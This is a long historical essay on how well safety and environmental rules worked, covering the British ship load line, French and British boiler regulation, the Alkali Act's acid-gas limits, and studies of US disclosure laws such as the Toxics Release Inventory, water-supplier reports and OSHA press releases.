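During the dispute, Sydney Buxton, a later president of the Board, told the Commons that 307 British ships had foundered or gone missing in the six years before the revision and 240 in the six years after it (Hansard, 1912). Two weeks later he gave a more detailed comparison at the request of a member who wanted to leave out the years when owners were only gradually loading deeper. The table below gives its totals for ships that foundered or disappeared, the losses most relevant to the load line. The last row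 is calculated from the others.

| | 1902–05 | 1908–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Ships that foundered or went missing | 151 | 124 |
| Net tonnage of those ships | 67,466 | 70,529 |
| Crew deaths | 902 | 1,011 |
| Passenger deaths | 31 | 197 |
| Average net tonnage of the fleet | 9,608,661 | 10,686,845 |
| Crew deaths per million tons of fleet per year | 31.3 | 31.5 |

Fewer ships were lost after the revision but more crew died, so the totals could be used to defend or criticise it. Relative to the size of the fleet, crew deaths hardly changed, and even that result depends on a few disasters. The notes to the table in Hansard (1912) attribute 311 of the later crew deaths to the *Waratah*, the *Loodiana* and the *Abhona*, and 63 of the earlier ones to the *Arequipa*. Without those four ships, crew deaths would have fallen from 839 to 700.

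A worse defect is that the totals mix ships with a new line and ships whose line had not moved. There is also no estimate of how many ships would have been lost under the old tables. If better construction alone would have cut the 307 losses by 30%, to 215, then the revision may have caused 25 losses. If it would have cut them by only 10%, to 276, the later total is 36 lower than expected and there is no sign of harm. In 1907 Muskerry had asked for a list of the ships that were loading deeper, with the extent of the change and the age and build of each. The list would have allowed a proper comparison with the rest of the fleet, but the government refused to compile it because of the expense.

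In 1912 two more ships whose freeboard the Board had reduced were lost. One court of inquiry named insufficient freeboard as the primary cause. The other did not blame freeboard but thought that the new tables allowed dangerously little of it. Buxton then appointed a committee under Sir Philip Watts, which reviewed casualty records, the experience of owners and masters, and seven years of damage to ships. It reported at the end of 1915 that insufficient freeboard had nothing to do with either loss and that the charge against the revision was unfounded. It conceded that some ships had become less comfortable because more water came on deck. The officers who wrote to Muskerry had therefore been right about how their ships behaved, but the committee thought they were wrong about the danger.

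The committee had better evidence than Parliament did, because it could examine individual ships and damage that fell short of a wreck. Its independence is more doubtful. It consulted the classification societies, three of which had recommended the 1906 tables. John Glover, who had attacked Plimsoll's book, chaired the largest society, Lloyd's Register, from 1899 to 1907. The Board had also not consulted sailors before the revision. When a member asked in 1912 whether it had heard any of them, Buxton replied, according to Hansard (1912), that he doubted their evidence would be of great value on a matter of calculation. The procedure for updating the limit was quick and expert, but it excluded the sailors, whose lives were at risk if the experts were wrong.

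### Whether the line saved lives

No quantitative study appears to isolate the effect of the 1876 Act or the 1890 Act. The best modern count of deaths covers only one trade and begins too late to compare deaths before and after either Act. Carter, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of life at sea from shipping British coal since 1890*, identified fatal accidents involving ships of all nations that carried coal from British ports. They found that officials had never systematically monitored whether the safety rules in place by 1890 were working, although the records would have allowed it.

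Their figures show that a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Seafarer deaths numbered 5,432 in the 1890s and 5,315 between 1900 and 1914, while the coal shipped rose from 504 million to 1,167 million tons. Deaths per million tons fell from about 10.8 to 4.6, although the line was compulsory for British ships throughout and the Board relaxed it in 1906. Carter and colleagues link a large part of the decline to the change from sail to steam. From 1875 to 1883, one in 39 seafarers on sailing ships died in accidents each year, compared with one in 73 across all ships.

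Ships had also been getting safer before the load line was introduced. Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar found in *Safety at Sea during the Industrial Revolution* that losses on ocean routes roughly halved between the 1780s and the 1820s. Adderley calculated that the foreign trade lost one life for every 4,600 tons of shipping in 1832–35 and one for every 13,000 tons in 1870–73. Part of the improvement in Adderley's figures may be due only to larger ships needing fewer sailors per ton.

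The closest thing to a test of a loading rule concerns timber. From 1839 to 1862 British law restricted deck cargo, which was thought to make ships capsize or founder. *Safety regulation at sea* (2000) compared losses from 1850 to 1872 and concluded that the restriction had increased them. It suggests that owners may have replaced deck cargo with more dangerous ways of earning money, or that crews became smaller or more careless. Plimsoll had cited the opposite result in 1876. Two investigators for Lloyd's had examined more than 6,800 timber voyages, and Plimsoll said they found far more deaths after the 1862 repeal, though he could not remember the figures. Given this disagreement, it would be unsafe to assume that a loading limit must save lives just because the physical reasoning behind it is sound.

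The mechanics are still the best evidence available that the load line made ships safer. A ship with more hull above the water can survive more flooding, and the law stopped owners from choosing how little to leave. The number of deaths this prevented is unknown. The fall from hundreds of deaths to dozens that Jones described had not happened by 1905, when about 300 crew members a year were still dying on British ships that foundered or disappeared.

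### Foreign ships and the 1930 convention

British owners had objected from the start that a load line would handicap them against foreign competitors. A ship limited to 5% less cargo than its rival earns about 5% less on a full voyage, while its wages and fuel cost much the same. An owner could escape the limit by registering the ship abroad. If cargo moved to more heavily loaded foreign ships, the law might shift the danger to other crews without reducing it.

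From 1906 foreign ships had to carry a load line if they visited British ports. This removed their advantage there, but not in trade between two foreign ports. It also raised the question of which country's tables should apply, since Britain and Germany could not easily accept each other's certificates while their tables differed so much. Britain narrowed the gap by relaxing its tables in 1906. Muskerry complained that Britain had gone down to the German standard, but he was only partly right, because in 1908 Germany adopted British requirements for closing hatches and other openings and the extra freeboard for the North Atlantic in winter.

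The Watts committee drafted simpler rules for an international conference, but the First World War prevented it from taking place. Under these rules, a ship could receive the freeboard in the tables only if its hatches, ventilators and machinery casings were strong enough. International agreement came with the Load Line Convention of 1930, under which governments surveyed and marked ships according to common rules. The convention allowed existing ships some leniency. According to the treaty text published by the Supreme Court of the Philippines, an older steamer that could not fully meet the rules for carrying timber on deck could still obtain a special timber line, but its government had to add a reasonable amount of freeboard to compensate.

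A common limit reduced the incentive to register a ship in a country with laxer rules, provided that ports enforced the limit. Sixty nations adopted a successor convention in 1966. Jones reports that European and Canadian authorities still recorded 3,197 breaches of the load line rules in 2005.

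## Case histories of steam boilers and acid fumes

Britain gave its ships a legal load line in 1890 but had no technical rules for factory boilers until 1902. France had prescribed the thickness of boiler plate since 1828. People in both countries counted boiler explosions, so we can compare a country that had a legal numerical limit for boilers with one that did not.

### A formula for boiler plate

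The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, a background paper for the World Bank, traces the French rule to a dispute over where steam engines could be installed. France had only about 200 of them at the start of the 1820s, and none had yet caused an accident. Fressoz's earlier *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820* (2014) recounts that Paris newspapers raised the alarm by reporting explosions in Britain and the United States. In March 1822 the interior minister banned high-pressure boilers within 70 metres of homes, which in effect banned them from cities. The Paris health council refused to apply the ban, pointing out that anyone could turn a low-pressure boiler into a high-pressure one by overloading the safety valve, so the ban threatened every steam engine in the city.

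The minister gave way and asked the Academy of Sciences for a technical solution. An ordinance of October 1823 required a second safety valve, out of the worker's reach, and two plugs made of an alloy that would melt at the temperature corresponding to the maximum pressure. State mining engineers had to test each boiler, stamp it and inspect it once a year. In 1828 an official circular added a formula for the thickness of the plates:

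t = 0.018*d*(*n* − 1) + 3

Here *t* is the minimum thickness in millimetres, *d* the inside diameter in centimetres, and *n* the working pressure in atmospheres. The formula subtracts one atmosphere because the air outside pushes against the steam. The constant 3 millimetres gave the boiler a solid body and made up for strength the iron lost through bending, heat and wear. A boiler 75 centimetres wide working at 5 atmospheres needed plates of 0.018 × 75 × 4 + 3 = 8.4 millimetres. At 8 atmospheres the same boiler needed 12.45 millimetres. The circular also capped the thickness at 14 millimetres, so a boiler at 8 atmospheres could be no more than about 87 centimetres wide.

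The mining administration wanted boilers to pass their pressure test even after long use. Iron plate varied greatly in quality, and the administration refused to rely on the trade's own grades, so it made every owner pay for a margin that allowed for bad iron. Fressoz puts this margin at ten times the working pressure, by doubling a test pressure of five times. But an ordinance of May 1828 had just cut the test to three times the working pressure for copper and wrought-iron boilers, so the real margin may have been smaller. Britain had no official standard, but in the 1850s an association of boiler owners in Manchester recommended a factor of five.

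Compliance was poor. In 1827 the mining engineer for the Haut-Rhin, in Alsace, reported that only four of the 20 boilers in his district had the melting plugs. Breaches were so common in the first half of the century that judges did not consider a breach sufficient grounds for conviction.

Fressoz argues that the French standards also protected industry from its neighbours. His clearest example is a gasometer, a tank for storing lighting gas, that the engineer Antoine Pauwels built in a residential part of Paris. It was ten times as large as the biggest in London, and influential neighbours wanted the government to remove it. The Academy took its precautions partly from British engineers and partly from Pauwels's own plant, and it proposed no maximum size. Officials then struck out the measures that required permanent supervision, because a visiting inspector could not verify them, and kept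 fixed devices such as guide rods. The rules of 1824 allowed anyone to put an equally large tank in the middle of any French city.

### Inspection by insurers

Britain had thousands of boilers by 1817, when the government rejected a bill to regulate those on steamboats. A retroactive standard would have been impractical, and exempting old boilers would have given their owners an unfair advantage over newcomers. Factory owners also objected to inspectors on their property. They argued that a prescribed design would soon be obsolete, and that nobody had a better reason to prevent an explosion than the owner whose capital it would destroy. Parliament held inquiries into boiler explosions in 1817, 1819, 1832, 1844 and 1870. These inquiries made the danger public, but factory boilers had no technical rules until 85 years after the first one.

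The threat of regulation had more effect than the inquiries. In 1854 a group of Manchester industrialists led by the engineer William Fairbairn founded an association to prevent explosions before the government stepped in. Members received five visits a year from a qualified engineer. Fairbairn refused to offer insurance because he thought owners who expected compensation would become careless. Few joined, and in the 1860s the association oversaw fewer than 2,000 boilers. Its chief engineer left in 1859 to set up a company that combined inspection with insurance and covered more than 10,000 boilers by 1865. Competitors followed, and by the 1880s insurers covered about half of Britain's roughly 100,000 boilers.

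Boiler insurance companies mainly did inspections. One charged 17 shillings a year per boiler for inspection and 3 shillings for insurance. Since it had to pay if a boiler exploded, it had good reason to inspect thoroughly. The premium depended partly on the boiler's size but mostly on its age.

Age mattered because boilers wear out. Suppose corrosion removes half a millimetre a year from one patch of the 8.4-millimetre plate in the earlier example. After ten years only 3.4 millimetres remain, although the maker complied with the formula and the boiler still carries the official stamp. Thick plate delays the failure of a neglected boiler, but only repeated inspection can show that failure is close. A French mining engineer came once a year, looked only at the outside and mostly checked that the required devices were present. The British insurer's engineer came five times a year and went inside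 on one of those visits, so he could see how far the corrosion had spread since the year before and tell the owner what to repair.

The two groups of inspectors also disagreed about who caused explosions. French mining engineers blamed workers for about a third of them, while British insurers in the 1850s blamed workers for only one in ten. Fressoz explains the gap by self-interest. An explosion from a worn plate reflected badly on the mining engineer who should have noticed it. He often concluded instead that the stoker, who was often dead, had been drunk or asleep. Insurers also had an interest, because they sold more policies if the law held owners responsible. Accident reports from either country are therefore weak evidence about causes, and the number of explosions is a better guide.

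### What the explosion counts show

According to Fressoz, about 6 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in both France and Britain in the 1860s, but only about 2 in 10,000 of the British boilers that insurers inspected. After more than 30 years of the formula, French boilers were thus no safer on average than British ones, most of which were not inspected by insurers. This comparison may be slightly unfair to the French rule, because coal was more expensive in France, so factories there adopted efficient high-pressure engines sooner, and the formula may have offset the extra danger. The British rate is also uncertain, because nobody took a census of boilers. Estimates for the 1860s include both 80,000 and 90,000 boilers, so 54 explosions in a year would give a rate of 6.75 or 6 per 10,000.

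Explosions and deaths in Britain fell from the 1870s, although the use of steam was growing. This is evidence that the gap between insured and uninsured boilers did not arise only because careful owners bought insurance. If insurers had only chosen boilers that would have survived anyway, the national rate would have stayed the same as they signed up more owners. The fall was also roughly the size expected if insurance caused the gap. If insurers covered one boiler in eight in the 1860s, a national rate of 6 implies a rate of about 6.6 for uninsured boilers. With half of all boilers insured and the insured and uninsured rates unchanged, the national rate would be about 4.3. The recorded rate for 1882–92 was 4.9.

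The table below lists Fressoz's figures for that period as yearly rates per 10,000 boilers. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Country | Explosions | People killed | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The French rate had fallen as far as the British one, which counts against giving British insurers all the credit. By then France had dropped its formula, and some French owners had begun to copy the British inspections. Better metal or design may also have helped both countries. The death rates differ more than the explosion rates do, since the average French explosion killed twice as many people. One possible reason is that the British counted smaller bursts. If so, serious explosions were rarer in Britain than the second column suggests.

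The Hartford company insured boilers in the United States on the British model from 1867, but it attracted few customers, and the country had no standards for boilers on land. Fressoz attributes part of the American rate to poor machines in remote sawmills, where hardly anyone supervised them. Private inspection protects only people whose employers buy it. Germany had the best record of the four, but Fressoz does not explain why.

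### Why France dropped the formula

French industrialists complained more and more about the thickness rule from the 1860s onward. The formula didn't account for the quality of the iron, so a maker who bought stronger plate still had to make it as thick. Large boilers with an internal furnace needed very heavy sheets. By then there were too many engines for the mining administration to inspect, so it increasingly delegated inspections to the industrialists, until nobody really applied the standard. A decree of January 1865 abolished both the required thickness and the mining engineers' annual visits. A second safety valve and a water-level indicator remained compulsory, and British owners generally fitted both anyway.

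In the same year manufacturers in Mulhouse founded an owners' association modelled on Fairbairn's. A decree of 1880 required every boiler to be inspected once a year, inside and out, but did not specify who should do it. France had replaced its rule about boiler plate with an inspection requirement. At the start of the twentieth century, however, owners' associations inspected only about 30% of the country's 100,000 boilers.

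Critics said that the formula had held back French industry, as others later said of Britain's speed limits on road locomotives. Fressoz disagrees. When the government held an inquiry in 1860 before a trade treaty with Britain, French boiler makers said that their British rivals were 30% to 40% cheaper. They blamed the price of coal, iron and copper and the larger British workshops with more machine tools. They did not blame the safety standard, though they had every reason to mention it if it had been losing them orders. Fressoz also attributes the smaller number of engines in France to more expensive coal and a less industrial economy. In his view, the need to write a standard led some of the best French physicists to study steam.

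His most interesting example is the water-tube boiler, which the French engineer Julien Belleville developed after 1850. It heats water inside narrow tubes instead of in one wide vessel. At 8 atmospheres, the formula required 4.26 millimetres of iron for a tube 10 centimetres wide, compared with 14 for a vessel 87 centimetres wide. The rule therefore rewarded narrow designs, which were also less dangerous, and Belleville advertised his boilers as explosion-proof. The Royal Navy chose them for its cruisers in the 1890s. The example supports a narrower conclusion than Fressoz's. It shows that a specification standard directs inventors towards whatever its formula rewards. This one rewarded small diameters but not better metal, so it probably encouraged the first improvement and discouraged the second.

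### Reports of explosions and the American steamboats

Britain had regulated steamboat boilers since 1852, but for factory boilers it tried mandatory disclosure before it set any technical rule. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required a boiler's owner or user to report an explosion to the Board of Trade, which could investigate the cause and hold a public inquiry. The Act set no thickness, pressure or inspection interval. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the insurers, because explosions were already falling when Parliament passed it and the insurers' business was still growing. It probably added most for the half of British boilers that no company inspected, because it put the causes of their explosions on record.

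The US Congress regulated steamboat boilers through three Acts, each more specific about who had to do what. Before the first, the House of Representatives commissioned the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study explosions. Fressoz writes that its engineers built a boiler with a thick glass plate to watch the water inside at extreme temperatures. In April 1838 the four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and left about 150 people dead or missing. The first Act, passed that year, told district judges to appoint inspectors, who had to certify that boilers were safe and that boats carried "suitable" lifeboats, but it defined neither word. The judges knew little about boilers, and many people who did had a financial interest in building steamboats, which disqualified them as inspectors. Standards therefore varied between districts.

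Congress passed the second Act in August 1852, 33 days after the *Henry Clay* was lost on the Hudson with at least 70 lives. The boat had been carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats while racing a competitor. The new law listed the permitted boiler materials, limited boiler pressure, required a water-pressure test and made pilots and engineers obtain licences. Local officials remained responsible for enforcement. In 1865 the *Sultana* headed north with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people on board, far more than it was designed to carry. The boiler exploded, killing an estimated 1,700 people. The boiler already violated the 1852 Act, so in 1871 Congress concentrated on enforcement. It created a central Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors had to meet uniform qualifications and could limit the number of passengers.

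This history explains well why the vague duty failed, but it cannot show how many lives the later Acts saved. Congress acted after exceptionally bad accidents, so deaths would probably have fallen in the following years even without a new law.

### The 95% rule for acid gas

Boiler explosions are rare, but a chemical works releases gas every day, and a chemist can measure it in the flue. British alkali works made soda from salt by the Leblanc process, whose first stage gave off hydrogen chloride, a gas that forms hydrochloric acid in water. The Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate* estimates that in the 1850s the industry processed 250,000 tons of salt a year and released 115,000 tons of the gas. The gas killed trees and crops, but landowners who sued usually lost because they could not prove which works had done the damage.

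Lord Derby and other landowners near St Helens, in Lancashire, obtained a House of Lords inquiry in 1862. Witnesses described ruined woodland and the expense of lawsuits. The inquiry also heard about a tower, invented by the manufacturer William Gossage in 1836, that condensed nearly all of the acid gas. The Alkali Act of 1863 was based on this tower and required works to condense at least 95% of the gas. If every works had only just complied, about 5,750 of the 115,000 tons produced each year would still have escaped, and the permitted amount would have grown with output.

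*The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862-1890* (Hawes, 1995) found that manufacturers had worked out the controls with Lord Derby before the inquiry met, and that the trade had agreed to the 95% requirement. In January 1863 a county court gave them another reason to cooperate when it awarded a farmer £11 against a copper-smelting firm and held that a victim could recover the full sum from any one of many polluters. This principle made regulation look safer than litigation while the Alkali bill was in Parliament, though a higher court later overturned it. In return for cooperating, the manufacturers obtained an exemption from other nuisance laws.

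Robert Angus Smith, the first inspector, had four sub-inspectors for the whole country. A works could hold its gas back while an inspector visited and release it after he left. Alfred Fletcher, one of the sub-inspectors, therefore designed an aspirator, a device that drew samples from the flue over several days, and sealed it to prevent tampering. Few works employed a trained chemist, and inspectors often had to explain to owners how to run their plant.

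The percentage was hard to check, because an inspector had to know how much gas the furnaces had produced as well as how much had escaped. In 1874 Parliament added a limit on concentration, which an inspector could check with only a sample from the flue. Each cubic foot of escaping air could contain no more than one-fifth of a grain of the acid, or about 0.46 grams per cubic metre. Under a concentration limit alone, however, a works at 0.4 grain could comply by doubling the air in its chimney, while releasing just as much acid. The Environmental Chemistry Group describes the new measure as a replacement for the percentage, but the later consolidating Act set both, which prevented works from evading the limit this way. That Act, the *Alkali, &c. Works Regulation Act 1906*, has since lost most of its sections, but the one on condensing hydrochloric acid gas was still on the official list of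 British legislation in April 2026.

### Best practicable means

Other fumes had no equivalent of Gossage's tower. Copper smelters released sulphur dioxide and arsenic, cement works released dust, and potteries that glazed with salt released the same acid gas as the alkali works. For many of these, any limit that the works could meet would have done little to protect the neighbours.

Smith and Fletcher instead favoured a duty to use the "best practicable means" of preventing a discharge. Under this duty a manufacturer had to do what was feasible at the time, and more once somebody found a better method. The Environmental Chemistry Group's *Robert Angus Smith and the pressure for wider and tighter pollution regulation* reports that manufacturers supported the approach too. Hawes finds the phrase in the 1874 Act, while the Group dates it to 1881. The 1881 Act also let a minister add new gases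 and processes to the law by order, without another parliamentary inquiry. By 1956 the inspectors were responsible for 1,794 processes in England and Wales.

Best practicable means is a goal-setting duty, so it tightens as technology improves, but the manufacturer is usually best placed to know what is practicable. Much therefore depended on how hard the inspectors pushed. Smith told the Royal Commission of 1876 that he had brought four prosecutions in all. His civil service colleagues were appalled, and after 1878 they instructed him to use the courts, though he remained reluctant. We cannot tell from the number of prosecutions alone whether nearly everyone complied or inspectors tolerated breaches.

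### Acid and hydrogen sulphide in St Helens

St Helens had sixteen chemical works in the early 1860s, and its experience shows how much depended on which gas the law regulated. Hawes concludes that the inspectors eventually managed to limit the acid gas, but he gives no series of measurements, so the size of the fall is unknown. Progress was uneven. The first two prosecutions under the Act were against firms in the town, and as late as 1881 councillors complained that works released gases at night, when the inspector was at home in Liverpool. By 1885 the town's medical officer knew of only accidental escapes of acid.

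Meanwhile, pollution from a different gas had worsened, partly because of the Act. Manufacturers used some of the condensed acid to make bleaching powder, but they poured much of it into the Sankey Brook. There it mixed with liquid draining from heaps of sulphur-rich waste, and the mixture gave off hydrogen sulphide. People could smell its rotten-egg odour up to eight miles from the stream. A works could meet the 95% limit and still contribute to this pollution, because the limit applied only to what went up the chimney.

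In 1873 the council asked firms to stop dumping acid, but agreed that the ban would begin only once the firms had found an arrangement that suited them. The firms did nothing at first, but agreed to stop in January 1877, while a Royal Commission was investigating the industry. Their spokesman, David Gamble, admitted that this was now easy because so many of them were using their acid to make bleaching powder. Then the price of bleaching powder fell and three of the oldest firms went bankrupt. By 1880, the council's tests showed that dumping had gradually returned to its former level.

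From 1881 it was an offence to let the acid and the alkali waste mix. This ban was as clear as the 95% rule, but much harder to enforce. The heaps covered more than 50 hectares and some were decades old, so inspectors could not tell whose waste was draining into the brook. Firms also lacked a cheap remedy. Chemists had been trying to recover the sulphur since the 1830s, but no method worked on a large scale until the 1880s. In 1890 just two St Helens manufacturers were using it, both with difficulty.

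Local politics made matters worse. An alkali manufacturer served as mayor for the first five years after St Helens became a borough in 1868, and the industry supported about a sixth of the population. Whenever anyone proposed stricter control of the waste, manufacturers predicted the ruin of the town. But these firms had the same influence when inspectors were enforcing the acid limit, so influence alone cannot explain why one gas fell and the other did not. It mattered more that the acid had a cheap remedy and came out of a chimney with a known owner.

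Pollution in St Helens was much lower by the early 1890s. Hawes attributes much of this to the decline of the Leblanc process, which was losing its market to the rival Solvay process. By the middle of the decade, a third of the town's Leblanc works had stopped operating. They left behind tens of thousands of tons of waste, which nobody treated until the twentieth century.

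## Statistical studies of what disclosure changes

Boiler explosions in Britain were already falling when reporting them became mandatory, so the effect of the reporting duty is hard to isolate. The effect of the US Toxics Release Inventory, probably the most praised disclosure law of its generation, is also hard to judge because nobody had counted the emissions before the law made factories report them.

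### The fall in reported emissions

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after the Bhopal disaster. According to Bui (2005), *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a manufacturing plant with at least ten full-time employees had to report its releases of any listed substance that it made or used above a set quantity. The employee minimum and the set quantity are both trigger thresholds. The list grew from just over 300 substances to more than 600 by 1995. Congress's auditors, the GAO, later gave the number as 581 in *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*.

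Between 1988 and 1994 reported releases fell by more than 45% overall and by more than half in 22 states. Fung and O'Rourke calculated that factories emitted 1.3 billion pounds less of the listed chemicals in 1995 than in 1988, under a programme that cost the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about $23 million a year. Over the same years, industrial emissions of two pollutants regulated under the Clean Air Act, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds, rose by around 5%. Fung and O'Rourke took this contrast as a provisional case for disclosure over conventional rules. The case is weak because the Clean Air Act had already produced its major improvements, and firms may have had easier cuts left to make in toxic chemicals.

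The bigger problem is that there is nothing to compare the fall with. Every plant above the thresholds had to start reporting at the same time, so no similar plants were exempt. The trend before the law is also unknown. If releases had already been falling by 8% a year, that trend alone would have cut them by 44% between 1988 and 1995.

Toffel, Dowell and Doshi partly avoided this difficulty by studying the chemicals that EPA added to the list later. In The Regulatory Review, Toffel and Dowell report that plants near their company's headquarters or its other plants improved more than isolated ones. Large plants did worse than small ones where few other establishments were nearby, perhaps because a dominant local employer can resist pressure from its neighbours, but they did no worse in crowded areas. Privately held firms did better than publicly traded ones. These differences suggest which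 firms are likely to respond to disclosure, but the size of the average response remains unknown because all the plants had to report.

### Share prices and refineries

Economists also looked for a response in the stock market. An event study estimates how a company's shares would have moved on a particular day based on the market as a whole. The difference between the actual and estimated movement is called an abnormal return. Bui summarises several such studies. Hamilton (1995) and Konar and Cohen (1997) found significant negative abnormal returns for companies in the Inventory when EPA announced the data. Khanna and colleagues (1998) found that chemical companies lost value after repeated announcements, once investors could compare each firm with its earlier figures. Firms that lost value then cut their on-site releases. They also sent more waste elsewhere, as did firms that had gained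 value. A plant that ships its waste away can report lower releases while producing as much waste as before.

Bui found a flaw in this work. The usual calculation treats each company's return as independent evidence, but EPA published all the companies' figures on the same day. Suppose the daily returns of 100 companies each have a typical error of 2%. If the errors are independent, the average return has an error of only 0.2%, and an average loss of 0.5% looks convincing. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, because the same news about oil or interest rates moved all the shares, the error of the average is about 0.9%, and the same loss could easily be chance. When Bui allowed for the shared date, she found virtually no significant abnormal returns for petroleum companies.

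Bui also examined what the refineries did. They were a good subject because they could not easily switch to chemicals outside the list, and because census data recorded their inputs, output and spending on pollution control. Their toxic releases fell, but not because they changed products or ingredients. The decline was most clearly associated with spending to control ordinary air pollutants such as sulphur oxides, which EPA already regulated with conventional rules. Equipment bought to meet those rules apparently removed some toxic chemicals too. She concluded that disclosure may have contributed, but that people had overstated its effect and underestimated that of the older regulation.

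Refineries in states with specific goals for reducing toxic releases also had significantly lower emissions relative to their output. Bui therefore thought disclosure most probably worked through state and local governments, which used the data to write stricter rules. Strong environmental movements could also explain the pattern, since states that have them may have both stricter goals and more pressure on firms. Michael Kraft, Troy Abel and Mark Stephan, in a paper for EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), analysed data on 11,353 facilities from 1991 to 1997. Membership of conservation groups was the best predictor of whether a state had more firms reducing their releases than increasing them. But their models explained little of the trend in the total waste firms produced, as one would expect if some of the pressure led firms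 to move waste around rather than produce less of it.

### How far to trust the reports

All these studies rely on figures that the polluters supplied, most of which were estimates. Fung and O'Rourke found that EPA inspected about 3% of firms a year and that up to a third of the facilities covered did not comply with the reporting rules. The missing reports may not change the total much, because an enforcement drive in Minnesota uncovered many firms that had failed to report, but they tended to be small polluters.

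Errors in the reports that firms did file are more troublesome. Some firms reclassified on-site recycling as "in-process recovery", which removed the chemicals from their reports but changed nothing at the factory. Other errors exaggerated the pollution. The NACWA, an association of American sewage authorities, found that firms reported acids as releases when they had used them up neutralising waste water and should have reported zero. A firm that corrected this mistake would appear to have made a large cut. ProPublica later investigated seemingly flagrant and dangerous emissions by companies in the Inventory, which by then covered more than 21,000 facilities, and found that the emissions had never happened.

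De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared firms' reports with readings from EPA's own air monitors. The large drops that firms reported did not always match the changes the monitors measured. This is good evidence against accepting the reported national fall as accurate, but it does not show that any particular firm misreported, because monitors also detect the same chemical from other sources.

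Researchers can also test the figures without a monitor, using Benford's law. In many large sets of measurements, about 30% of the numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, but invented or guessed figures tend not to follow this pattern. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, built on this method and concluded that reports on lead had become more reliable. That is encouraging for users of recent data, but it makes the long-run trend harder to interpret, because some of the change over time comes from how firms counted.

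The reporting requirements also changed. In December 2006, EPA let more facilities file a short form that omitted the detailed quantities, to reduce companies' paperwork. Congress reversed the change in 2009.

### Water suppliers that had to report their own breaches

Drinking water offers a much better test because American suppliers have long had to keep contaminants below legal limits, so a record of breaches existed before anyone had to tell customers about them. In 1996 Congress required every community supplier to produce an annual report listing its violations, and the first reports covered 1998. When EPA issued the rule implementing this requirement, it expected the reports to help customers make decisions about their own health (EPA 1998).

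A supplier's duty to disclose its report depended on how many customers it had. A supplier with up to 500 only had to provide the report on request, and one with up to 9,999 had to publish it, for instance in a local newspaper. A supplier with at least 10,000 had to mail it to customers, and one with at least 100,000 also had to post it online. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead used the 10,000-customer threshold in *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), a study of 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the mailing requirement cut violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Before the law, a large supplier broke the rules about once every two years, so the overall cut would leave one violation roughly every three to three and a half years.

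*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022), the national follow-up, matched suppliers by their characteristics and earlier violations and compared them across all three size thresholds. Health violations fell by about 33%, apparently because of the duty to disclose itself, whatever the method of delivery. Mailing and online posting may have reduced them further, but the evidence for that was less robust. If this holds for the whole country, the large difference between mailers and non-mailers in Massachusetts is hard to explain. However, no community supplier was wholly exempt, so the effect of the basic duty is harder to separate from the effects of anything else that changed in 1998.

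The two studies also give different explanations for why suppliers improved. Bennear and Olmstead had suggested that suppliers feared a political reaction from customers. They thought it unlikely that managers learned anything from the reports, because suppliers already had to monitor their water and report violations to the state. Baker and colleagues found no difference in suppliers' responses by customers' race, income or politics, and took this as evidence against political pressure. They now thought the most likely explanation was that managers had learned from the reports, but could not test it. Market pressure is implausible on either account, because suppliers are local monopolies and people drink only a tiny fraction of the water they buy.

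The improvement lasted for at least the four years that the national data cover. It showed no sign of the fading that the "telltale heart" effect predicts, though fading may take longer than four years to appear.

Baker and colleagues checked whether suppliers had exchanged one danger for another. Extra disinfectant kills more microbes but can react with other substances in the water to form potential carcinogens. Violations for these by-products did not rise as microbial violations fell. Suppliers may also have tested their water at convenient times or places, which is harder to rule out. An earlier study in Massachusetts had found such behaviour, and checking for it nationally would have required paper records from more than 46,000 suppliers.

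The national violation data are also incomplete. Government auditors estimated that states correctly reported 76% of health violations to EPA. If that share had dropped to 51% after the annual reports began, it would have produced the entire 33% fall without any change in the water. Nothing suggests a drop of that size, but the measured fall depends on how steadily states reported violations. New requirements for the annual reports take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Massachusetts environment department's *EPA 2027 Consumer Confidence Report Rule Revisions*.

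### Press releases above a penalty cutoff

In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection exceeded $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. This policy allows an unusually clean test of the effect of publicity. A firm with a penalty of $41,000 probably ran its workplace much like a firm with a penalty of $39,000, but only the first appears in the local paper. OSHA did not disclose the cutoff, so employers had no reason to bargain for a penalty just below it. The policy is not mandatory disclosure in the strict sense, because the regulator publishes the information and no statute requires it to.

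Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to measure how other employers reacted. Johnson (2017), a draft under the same title, details the comparison, which covers workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of the penalised firm. Inspectors later found 73% fewer violations at these neighbours when the firm's penalty was just above the cutoff than when it was just below. OSHA visits less than 1% of workplaces a year, so the figure applies only to neighbours that were later inspected. However, Johnson also found fewer inspections prompted by a death or another very serious accident, and those do not depend on where OSHA chooses to look.

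The article is best known for the claim that one press release achieves as much as 210 inspections. Johnson's draft had put the number at 40 or more. *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, confirms that the 73% fall in violations did not change between the two versions. The comparison with inspections depends on further assumptions about how much each inspection deters, so it deserves less weight than the fall in violations.

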